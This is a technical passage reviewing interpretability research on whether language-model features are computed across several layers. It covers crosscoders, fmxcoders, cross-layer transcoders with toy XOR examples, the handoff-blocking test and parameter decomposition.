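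The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names and 1 for one that fires at full strength only when both are present. Doubling a surname's vector creates no excess. The team then measured how much of the excess arose in the neuron's own non-linear function, for neurons that feed directly into the head in layer 16. The median was about 23%, so most of the combining had happened in earlier MLPs. The team warns that the experiment is complicated and involved many subjective choices, though the results held up when those choices were varied.

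Two findings count against the opposite proposal, in which the work happens in two separate stages. Early layers would scramble the names, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer looked alike, and later layers would look up the scrambled names. A probe should then be unable to read the athlete's sport at first and suddenly become able to. Instead, the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, although it did jump between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs also wrote longer vectors for the names of known athletes than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames, whereas pure scrambling would treat the two alike.

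One neuron in layer 5 both amplifies existing information and computes something new. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it is more active for the baseball player 89% of the time. Its input weights partly line up with its own output weights (a cosine similarity of 0.456) and, more weakly, with the directions that boost baseball in the model's answer. The neuron thus responds in part to baseball information already in the stream and adds to it. But removing those directions from its input weights only lowered the 89% figure to 83%, so the neuron must also respond to something else about the athletes. It also affects the answer, since replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

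It would therefore be wrong to assign this lookup to a single layer or to treat layers 2 to 6 as one wide layer. Saying that it happens across those layers is defensible if one states the accuracy used to define where the range ends. However, the experiments rule out only the pure form of joint writing. Some neurons in different layers may still work in parallel, and the team says it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the mechanism.

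### When two layers hold the same feature

The athlete study began with a known property. To find out how common shared features are in general, researchers have trained dictionaries on several layers at once. This requires a rule for when a latent at layer 5 and a latent at layer 6 count as the same feature.

One rule for counting features at different layers as the same feature is that they must have the same direction. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) on residual-stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every layer. The researchers expected latents to switch on at some layer and then stay on, since the stream preserves what layers write.

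What they found was less tidy. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single token a latent was usually active at only one. To put numbers on this, they treated the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ as a distribution over layers,

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

where $x_{t,\ell}$ is the stream at that token after layer $\ell$ and $h_j$ is the latent's activation. The distribution has zero variance if the latent is active at only one layer. Pooled over tokens, an average latent's variance came to between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's pooled variance. The same latent might be active at layer 3 for one token and at layer 9 for another, and rarely at both for the same token.

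So it would often be wrong to call a latent in such a dictionary a "layer-9 feature" just because it was active at layer 9 on one token. The underlying features may still last for more than one layer. If a feature's direction drifts, one latent will stop matching it and another will start to. The SAE also kept only the 32 strongest latents for each vector, after rescaling every vector to the same variance. As the stream grows, an unchanged contribution becomes a smaller part of it and may drop out of the top 32.

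Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates each layer's stream into the coordinates of the last layer. Latents were then active at somewhat more layers for a given token, but the overall pattern was similar. The researchers regard drift, perhaps together with the increasing size of what each layer adds to the stream, as a significant obstacle to identifying meaningful variables with SAEs.

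### Crosscoders

A crosscoder uses a different rule: activity at two layers belongs to the same feature if it occurs on the same inputs, whatever the directions. For each token, the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues reads the activations $a^\ell$ of all the layers it covers and computes one list of latent activations $f$ for all of them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, a^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

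From this list it rebuilds the activations of each layer separately:

$$\hat a^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^\ell_{\text{dec}}$$

Latent $i$ therefore has a different decoder vector $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ at each layer. The direction of this vector may change from layer to layer, which accommodates drift. Its length, or decoder norm, indicates how strongly the latent figures in that layer's activations. Training minimises

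$$\sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell - \hat a^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises active latents so that only a few are active at a time.

The form of the penalty has some effect on which latents look local. Suppose a latent is active at strength 2 and has a decoder vector of length 1 at each of 18 layers. Before weighting by $\lambda$, it adds 2 × 18 = 36 to the penalty, the same as 18 separate single-layer latents with that strength and vector length. Merging them therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, so Lindsey and colleagues could compare the loss directly with that of ordinary SAEs. If they had treated the 18 vectors as one long vector, its length would be $\sqrt{18}$ and the merged latent would add only about 8.5.

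Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up that compared the two versions on crosscoders spanning two models instead of several layers. Summing the lengths encouraged latents that belonged to only one model, while using the joint length produced none. Whether a latent appears to belong to one model or both therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the dictionary, and there is no obvious reason why the same would not be true of layers.

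Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design, which joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, but they dropped it. They write that it might suit cross-layer superposition better, but it produces only one set of latent activations for the whole stack, so they could not plot how the activations change from layer to layer. The basic crosscoder also uses late layers to reconstruct early ones, although no information flows from late layers to early ones in the model itself. The activation of a crosscoder latent describes a token's whole passage through the layers and does not correspond to any one step in the computation.

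### What 18 layers share

In work they describe as preliminary, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. When the crosscoder had as many latents as the SAEs combined, its loss was substantially lower, because one crosscoder latent could replace many near-copies in different SAEs.

When the comparison was by training compute instead, the SAEs did better. Training a crosscoder with 1,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 1,000 latents each, so if the layers had nothing in common, the crosscoder would need about 18 times the compute to match the SAEs. At large compute budgets it needed about twice the compute, so the layers of this model evidently have a lot in common. But much of that overlap would arise simply because features persist from layer to layer, and a lower loss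 does not show that several layers computed anything together.

Most latents in a random sample of 50 had a decoder norm that peaked at one layer and was smaller before and after it. In some, the norm dropped suddenly on either side of the peak. More often it faded gradually, and many latents had substantial norms at most or all layers. The decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even between layers where the norm stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model does not just pass these features along.

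Lindsey and colleagues warn that a gradual rise in a feature's strength across layers may not mean that several layers build the feature together. One layer might produce it unambiguously and the next might amplify it. They think that telling these two cases apart would ideally take an analysis of the circuit.

The rise may also occur because a decoder vector captures whatever differs in a layer's activations when the latent is active, including differences that exist before the model has computed the feature. In the small network, take a latent that is active when both inputs are 1. Before layer 1 runs, the average input is (1, 1) when the latent is active and (1/3, 1/3) when it is not. If this were the only latent, its best decoder vector there would be (2/3, 2/3), with a length of 0.94. Further latents for the separate inputs could account for some of this difference, but not necessarily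 all of it. The fading after the peak may occur because Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations separately, so a feature that one layer writes and no other layer changes would seem to shrink as the residual stream grows.

A restricted variant of the crosscoder tested whether neighbouring layers fall into natural groups. Each latent could read and rebuild only a window of $K$ consecutive layers. If features typically spanned four layers, for example, the loss should improve quickly up to $K=4$ and then level off. Instead, it improved fairly evenly from $K=1$ (ordinary SAEs) to $K=18$ (the full crosscoder). The experiment therefore did not identify a block of layers that could replace the single layer as the unit for localization claims.

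Another variant supports the view that individual layers do identifiable work. It read the residual stream just before one MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents' decoder norms separated them into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. The latents found only in the output look like features that this MLP newly computed. One of them was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for the particular words. For latents found in both places, the directions before the MLP and in its output were only weakly similar. This suggests a mechanism for drift, in which an MLP passes on many features without any non-linear change but writes them in a different direction.

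"Written in this layer" has a fairly clear meaning for a newly computed feature. But the dictionary covered only one MLP, so it could not show whether neighbouring layers wrote part of the same feature.

### Present at seven layers, read from two

Decoder norms describe where a latent appears in the activations. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) asked instead how many layers the crosscoder reads a latent from. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT2-Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B. For each latent they calculated two scores, each from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally).

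Norm coherence uses the decoder norms $N_{i,\ell}$ of latent $i$ at each layer:

$$c^{\text{n}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell N_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell N_{i,\ell}}$$

Functional coherence has the same form, but it uses the relative change in the latent's activation $z_i$ when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$:

$$c^{\text{f}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{i,\ell}}, \qquad S_{i,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right]$$

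$\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, a latent over three layers with equal decoder norms has a norm coherence of 3. If the first layer contributes 0.9 to the latent's activation of 1 and the other two contribute 0.05 each, its functional coherence is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 0.9, or about 1.1.

Real crosscoders showed the same kind of gap. In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. The crosscoder detects these features from about two layers on average, although their decoder norms alone would suggest that they span nearly all eight.

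Demou and colleagues treat this as a failure of the standard crosscoder and propose a new version, the fmxcoder, with two changes. The first is factorization. A standard crosscoder has separate weights for every layer, and nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at the next. The fmxcoder builds all of them from shared factors. In the simpler of its two forms, the encoder weight between stream dimension $j$ and latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

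$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_r A_{jr}\, B_{ir}\, C_{\ell r}$$

where $A$ holds directions, $C$ holds patterns over layers and $B$ says how much of each combination a latent uses. The main results come from a more flexible form, with about as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

The second change is layer masking. During training, each layer's input is zeroed with 5% probability at each token, but the crosscoder must still rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer's input. A latent that relies on a single layer disappears whenever that layer is masked, so training favours latents that draw on several.

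To test how useful the latents are, Demou and colleagues used six classification tasks, such as recognising a news topic or a programming language. In each task they picked the single latent that best separated the classes and calculated its F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most examples of a class and on few others. The averages over the six tasks were as follows:

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorization only | Factorization and masking |
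|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorization accounts for the whole gain in probing. Functional coherence stayed at about 2 with either factorization or masking alone, and roughly doubled when the two were combined. Demou and colleagues explain that masking creates pressure to use more layers, while the shared factors let a change at one layer carry over to the others. Masking also lowered the F1 scores by 5 to 9 points, so the latents that did best on these tasks were not the ones that drew on the most layers.

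There is some evidence that latents with high functional coherence are more meaningful. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma2-2B, a latent for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for verbs of advocacy scored 7.1, while latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. A language model judge also found 3 to 13 times as many latents with a clear concept in the masked fmxcoders as in the standard crosscoders. But the two differ in both factorization and masking, so this comparison can't show that broader reading caused the increase. The main results also come from only one training run per variant.

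### From the dictionary to the network

Functional coherence measures a property of the crosscoder. The test sets values in the crosscoder's input to zero and leaves the language model's computation unchanged. We can therefore infer from a latent spread across layers that several layers computed the feature only if we have some reason to think the crosscoder reads a feature from the layers that wrote it.

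A crosscoder latent can have high functional coherence even when only one layer writes the feature. Suppose that the first of eight layers writes a feature at strength 1 and no other layer changes it, so the feature is present after all eight. A latent can read it from the first layer alone, with weight 1, or from all eight, with a weight of 1/8 each. Both versions are active at strength 1 whenever the feature is present, but functional coherence is 1 for the first and 8 for the second.

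Now suppose each of the eight layers writes an eighth of the feature. Because the stream is a running sum, it contains the complete feature after the eighth layer, and a latent that reads only that layer has a functional coherence of 1. A latent that gives more weight to the earlier layers, where the feature is weaker, can draw equally on all eight and score 8. A latent can therefore have any score from 1 to 8 in either network. Masking makes the higher score more likely in both, because it rewards latents that still work when any one layer is missing.

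The low scores of standard crosscoders therefore do not show that features are local to one or two layers, nor do the higher scores of masked fmxcoders show that many layers build a feature together. The latent for US states and cities might reflect a feature that was complete before the first of the eight layers and persisted through all of them. But persistence can't fully explain the higher scores, because a digit is readable from the embedding onwards and the digit latent scored only 1.0. Perhaps one layer is enough to detect a digit, while detecting a broader concept benefits from reading several.

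Training a dictionary on what each layer adds, instead of on the stream, would at least avoid counting persistence as new writing. Cross-layer transcoders take this approach by predicting MLP outputs. But amplification would still look like joint writing, because in both cases several layers add vectors along the feature's direction.

Studying weights also avoids the problem of persistence, since the weights of layer 5 contain nothing inherited from layer 4. Shi and colleagues review methods that split a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components. One of them, attribution-based parameter decomposition, recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some with representations distributed across layers. A successor that needs less compute finds components that each lie within one weight matrix, so someone has to group the pieces of any mechanism that spans layers.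 The researchers knew the correct groups in the toy networks and left a method for finding them to later work. No inventory of mechanisms that cross layers exists yet for large language models.

It is also unclear how much a model could gain from cross-layer superposition. Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for features spread across layers, and they argue that adding up the layers' widths is not a valid way to get one. For a single layer, the theory of superposition relates the number of features to the layer's width. In one such result, a single linear map can read back every combination of up to $k$ active features only if the width grows nearly as fast as $k^2$. If adding up the widths were valid, eight equally wide layers would allow $k$ to be up to about 2.8 times larger than one layer would.

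Part of the difficulty is deciding what reads the features. A crosscoder reads all eight layers side by side, but a later layer of the model receives only their running sum, which is no wider after eight layers than after one. The layers' activations also depend on one another, and a bound would have to take both facts into account. If the latents that seem to span many layers mostly reflect one layer producing a feature and later layers amplifying it, the existing bounds for a single point in the network may already describe the relevant limit.

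## Telling one shared step from a sequence of steps

When layers write a feature jointly, they leave the same readings in the residual stream as when one layer writes it and later layers amplify it. Those readings therefore can't show whether layers merged by a dictionary share a step. The cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary now widely used to trace circuits, merges layers when this gives a shorter description. The merged description is sometimes right, but it sometimes leaves out a step.

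### How a cross-layer transcoder works

A transcoder is a dictionary that imitates an MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents. Researchers can train a separate transcoder for each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^k$ is the input to the MLP of layer $k$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of the MLP of layer $\ell$, the CLT calculates

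$$z^k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^k_{\text{enc}}\,x^k\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, z^k$$

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to 0 and leaves the rest alone. Each latent has one encoder vector, but it has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert y^\ell-\hat y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{k,i}\tanh\big(\gamma\,\lVert W^k_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, z^k_i\big)$$

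where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants and $\lVert W^k_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$ is the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out at 1, so a strongly active latent costs close to a fixed fee.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and replaced every MLP with the CLT's predictions. For the 18-layer model, the replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the CLT's remaining errors back in as constants and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the direct effect of one latent on another is linear, so they can draw the computation as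 a graph with latents as nodes and weighted arrows between them. Because attention is fixed, the graph does not explain why a head attended where it did.

### One feature in place of seven

Ameisen and colleagues chose CLTs because graphs from per-layer transcoders contain long chains of near-copies. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen. The CLT represents the whole chain with latents at layer 1. With 10 million latents in each dictionary, they report an average path length of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained an open CLT on Llama-3.2-1B. In *CLT-Forge*, they also attribute the size of per-layer graphs partly to duplicated features.

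There is a good argument that the shorter graph is also more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep amplifying a feature to keep it legible, because the residual stream grows with depth. Seven Copenhagen latents would then be one feature amplified repeatedly, and asking which of the seven layers recognises Copenhagen would have no useful answer. Describing the feature as a chain of copies is also fragile, because if the dictionary misses one copy, the researcher can't trace the path any further back. Training from another seed can also move a computation to another layer, so an account in terms of features is more likely to carry over to other models than one in terms of layer numbers.

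The graphs' predictions also partly hold up in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another according to the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because an experiment with attention held fixed is almost bound to confirm the direct arrows, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. When the team disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the mismatch grew over further layers.

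Ameisen and colleagues also point out that the short CLT graph for Copenhagen leaves out interactions between latents that appear in the per-layer graph. There, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce one another. If the model really works this way, they write, the CLT is "mechanistically unfaithful" in this case.

### A network that takes two steps

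*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from 2026, develops this worry with a network whose workings are known. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 for true or −1 for false. Layer 0 has four neurons and layer 1 has one:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

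$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$ and $f=0$. If $a=b$, then $e$ and $f$ are both 0. So $e+f$ is 1 when the first XOR holds, $g+h$ is 1 when the second does, and $i$ is 1 only when both do. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream. Layer 1 reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, not the original inputs, so the network takes two steps.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight latents at layer 0 and none at layer 1. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four each responded when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both outputs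 perfectly, but their layer-1 latents read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does.

A single latent shows how layer 0 can predict layer 1. Take

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

This latent is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. When it is active, it can write 1 along $e$ and $g$ as part of layer 0's output, and 1 along $i$ as layer 1's output. Four latents of this kind reproduce $i$ on every input. Eight more, for the inputs on which just one XOR holds, complete layer 0's output. These twelve latents form a lookup table that is less compact than the one the trained CLT found. A graph drawn from either table would have arrows straight from the raw inputs to $i$, but in the network the inputs affect $i$ only through $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

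### Why skipping a step is cheap

The sparsity penalty rewards this shortcut. Suppose that something has to write a vector of length $w$ to each of $N$ layers. A single latent active at strength 1 can do it with $N$ decoder vectors, or $N$ latents can do it with one each. While tanh is still close to a straight line, the costs are proportional to

$$\sqrt{\underbrace{w^2+\dots+w^2}_{N}} = w\sqrt N \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{w+\dots+w}_{N} = Nw$$

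The single latent is cheaper by a factor of $\sqrt N$, the discount that Lindsey and colleagues kept out of their crosscoder.

In the XOR network, the layer-0 latent for (1, −1, 1, −1) has a decoder length of $\sqrt2$ if it writes $e$ and $g$. A separate latent at layer 1 that writes $i$ would add 1, for a total of 2.41. If the layer-0 latent writes $i$ as well instead, its length is $\sqrt3$, or 1.73. So the CLT's penalty is lower if it skips the second step.

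In the four-layer network from earlier, which detects whether two inputs are both 1, layers 1 and 2 each add 0.5 along one direction, and layer 4 turns the total into an output of 0.6. One CLT latent at layer 1 can correctly describe the step shared by layers 1 and 2 by writing 0.5 for each. But the same latent can also write 0.6 for layer 4, and the description then omits layer 4's thresholding step. The penalty for using this single latent is $\sqrt{0.86}$, or about 0.93, while a separate latent for layer 4 would bring the total to 1.31.

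The researchers argue that a shallow imitation of a deep computation can keep its saving even though it usually needs many more latents. Some latents at layer 0 have to be active anyway to predict that layer's output, and once they are active, further decoder vectors reduce the saving only slightly. A lookup table works easily for 16 inputs, but the researchers accept that it may be infeasible for the far larger range of inputs that a language model receives.

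Their preferred remedy is to add the lengths for each layer separately. In the XOR example, both options would then have a penalty of $\sqrt2+1$. However, someone who tried this on a Qwen 3 model commented on the study online that it made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers. The tanh may be part of the reason. If $\gamma w=1$, four separate latents have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05. A single latent with four decoder vectors has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96 if one joins the vectors and tanh(4) = 1.00 if one adds their lengths, so the reduction is nearly the same either way. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which limits how many layers it can skip and means training takes less compute.

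### Early layers in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

If the incentive matters in practice, CLTs for language models should use more latents in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. The researchers trained both on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and a joint loss over all layers. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

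They also compared existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With the per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the model's top prediction built up steadily over the layers. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from latents at layers 0 and 1. This comparison is less well controlled than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two dictionaries.

Both results are also what one would expect from a CLT that works as intended. A graph assigns a latent to the layer where it reads, even if it writes mostly to later layers. Collapsing seven Copenhagen latents into layer 1 therefore shifts attribution to layer 1, whether or not the model took any real steps in between. The researchers call this evidence indirect and note that a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look just like a shortcut past the layers between.

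The concentration in early layers is not universal. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents for each token, and the division among layers is learned during training. A latent counts once however many layers it writes to, so the method should strongly favour skipping steps. Even so, most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents each, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, while the last layer received 0.9. A second CLT, whose training penalised the number of active latents instead of fixing it, peaked at the same layer. But some early layers received more latents than they should need, given how hard they are to predict. Layer 3, for example, received 13.8. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how lightly the method penalises writing to later layers.

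Results from image models are also mixed. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found that each layer's output came mainly from latents at the same layer for tokens representing patches of an image, but from latents at many depths for the token that summarises the whole image. The incentive to skip is therefore real, but how much it shapes a CLT depends on the model and the token.

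### The licence text

A case from Gemma 2 2B shows how much the choice of dictionary can matter. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of latents combine to produce this prediction. One promotes words about selling, such as "sold" and "sale", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this reading, the model uses general grammar with some memorised corrections.

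The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb latents. Its main latents connect almost directly to layers 0 and 1, where latents mostly identify individual tokens, so the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

The researchers checked whether the verb latents respond to anything besides this licence. Eleven of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs activated them, and none of 20 control prompts did. Steering the latents in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that the model has a general direction for verb form that affects its output, but it does not fully establish what the model does with the real licence. The researchers acknowledge that the model may look the phrase up, and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

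A toy example makes the memorisation story somewhat more suspect. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that replaces each input by its absolute value, using the formula

$$|x_j|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

On varied data, the transcoder found these two terms for every input. Olah then made one particular data point, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder gained a latent that was active on that point and produced the whole output, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three. The network processes this point like any other, so only the transcoder had memorised it. A much-copied licence is a repeated data point of this kind. But the transcoder in this example covers a single layer, so per-layer dictionaries can't be the standard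 of truth either.

Olah's tentative remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised latent, but some other latents were still slightly rotated.

### Whether correct predictions are enough

Olah calls a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original. One commenter in the online discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* preferred a more practical standard, on which faithfulness is about generalisation. The commenter thought the study should look for new inputs, such as values other than 1 and −1, on which the CLT and the XOR network disagree.

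One is easy to find for the twelve-latent lookup table. The table below compares the lookup table with the network on three ordinary inputs and one new input.

| Input $(a,b,c,d)$ | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | $i$ in the network | $i$ in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

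On the new input, the unusually large $a$ pushes $e$ up to 2, which is enough to activate layer 1 even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. The lookup table still predicts layer 0's output correctly but gets layer 1's wrong, so anyone who trusted the table would miss a way the network can fail.

One of the study's researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than this. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, but their circuits would differ. The commenter answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

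The commenter's standard may well be enough for someone who only wants to predict a model's outputs. A claim about layers has to meet the stricter standard and correctly predict the effects of interventions as well as the outputs on new inputs, because networks with identical outputs can divide the work differently between their layers. For example, if a researcher deletes the neuron in layer 1, the XOR network can no longer produce $i$, but an account in which layer 0 supplies $i$ gives no reason to expect this.

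### Blocking the handoff

The study recommends an intervention aimed at exactly this distinction. If two layers share a step, the later one does not need the earlier one's result. If they form a sequence, it does. The test for an earlier layer A and a later layer B goes as follows:

1. Run the model and record what A adds to the stream.
2. Run it again, but remove that addition (or replace it with its average) from what B receives.
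3. Leave the addition in the stream for every other layer, and see whether the behaviour survives.

If we hide layer 1's addition from layer 2 in the four-layer network, layer 2 still adds its 0.5, because it reads only the two original inputs. Layer 4 still receives the full total of 1, and the output stays at 0.6. Layers 1 and 2 therefore share a step. Ordinary ablation of layer 1 does not reveal this, because it also removes the addition from layer 4's input and cuts the output by 83%. Hiding both layers' additions from layer 4 reduces the output to 0, so layer 4 performs a further step.

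If we hide $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from layer 1 of the XOR network, that layer's neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1)=0$ for every input and $i$ never appears, even though the four intermediate values are still in the stream. Replacing the four values with their averages gives the same result, since each averages 1/4 and their sum only just reaches the threshold. The layers therefore form a sequence, which the CLT missed. The choice of measure also matters, because the damaged network always answers "false" and so is right on 12 of the 16 inputs. The damage shows only on the four inputs where the answer should be "true".

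Google DeepMind's experiment on athletes was a test of this kind. Like that experiment, any such test leaves open the possibility that the later layer has only come to rely on something trivial.

A failed test also does not show which kind of sequence is present, because amplification fails it too. To separate amplification from a multi-step circuit, the study suggests comparing the directions in which the two layers write. It takes a right angle between them as unambiguous evidence of two different features. That is too strong, because an MLP may rewrite a feature in a new direction, as Lindsey and colleagues' results suggest. It is safer to also compare the inputs on which the features are active, since a rewritten feature is active on the same inputs as before. In the XOR network, $e$ and $i$ are each active on four inputs but share only two, so layer 1 must have computed something new.

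A passed test is not conclusive either, because the later layer may have received the intermediate result by another route, such as from a third layer that computed a copy. Researchers therefore have to block every route they know of.

### Splitting the weights

A CLT can describe a step that the network doesn't take because it has weights of its own. Parameter decomposition removes this freedom by splitting up the network's actual weights. Each component is a list of numbers as long as the network's full list of weights, so it may include weights from one layer or from several. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, train the components to meet three conditions:

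- Together they add up to the original weights.
- On any input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each is as simple as possible, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank and that it involves few layers.

In the XOR network, no weight in layer 0 writes to $i$. Components that add up to the true weights can therefore represent layer 0 as computing $i$ only if they include weights that cancel out.

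Braun and colleagues tested the method on a network in which two layers jointly compute 100 functions. For each input $x_j$, the network must return $x_j+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)$, but each layer has only 25 neurons, so every neuron has to help compute several functions. The method found components that mostly corresponded to single functions and used neurons in both layers, much as the original network did. The components matched single functions less well than in a one-layer version of the task, with more of them covering two functions at once.

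Their measure of a neuron's contribution multiplies how strongly it reads an input by how strongly it writes the matching output, so it records each layer's direct contribution and leaves out anything layer 1 passes to layer 2. This makes the example a good model of a shared step, but the example does not show how the method treats a sequence of steps.

The two toy networks suggest that the answer depends on which weights work together. In the XOR network, the weights for $e$ and the weights for $i$ matter on different inputs, which is a reason to put them in separate components. In the four-layer network, layers 1, 2 and 4 all matter on the same single input. A decomposition that uses as few active components as possible would put them all in one, and the simplicity penalty would not discourage this, because it is summed over matrices. Braun and colleagues suggest thinking of components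 as steps in the network's algorithm, but a component may also contain a whole sequence of steps that always run together, and the handoff test would still be needed to find them.

The original method needs a lot of computing resources because every component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced this requirement by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another.

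In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied an improved version of the method to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces that the model uses, of which 205 matter for an average token. They count the other pieces as unimportant only if any combination of them can be removed without much effect on the output, including combinations that a search has chosen to do the most damage. This rules out treating two pieces as unimportant merely because their effects cancel when both are present.

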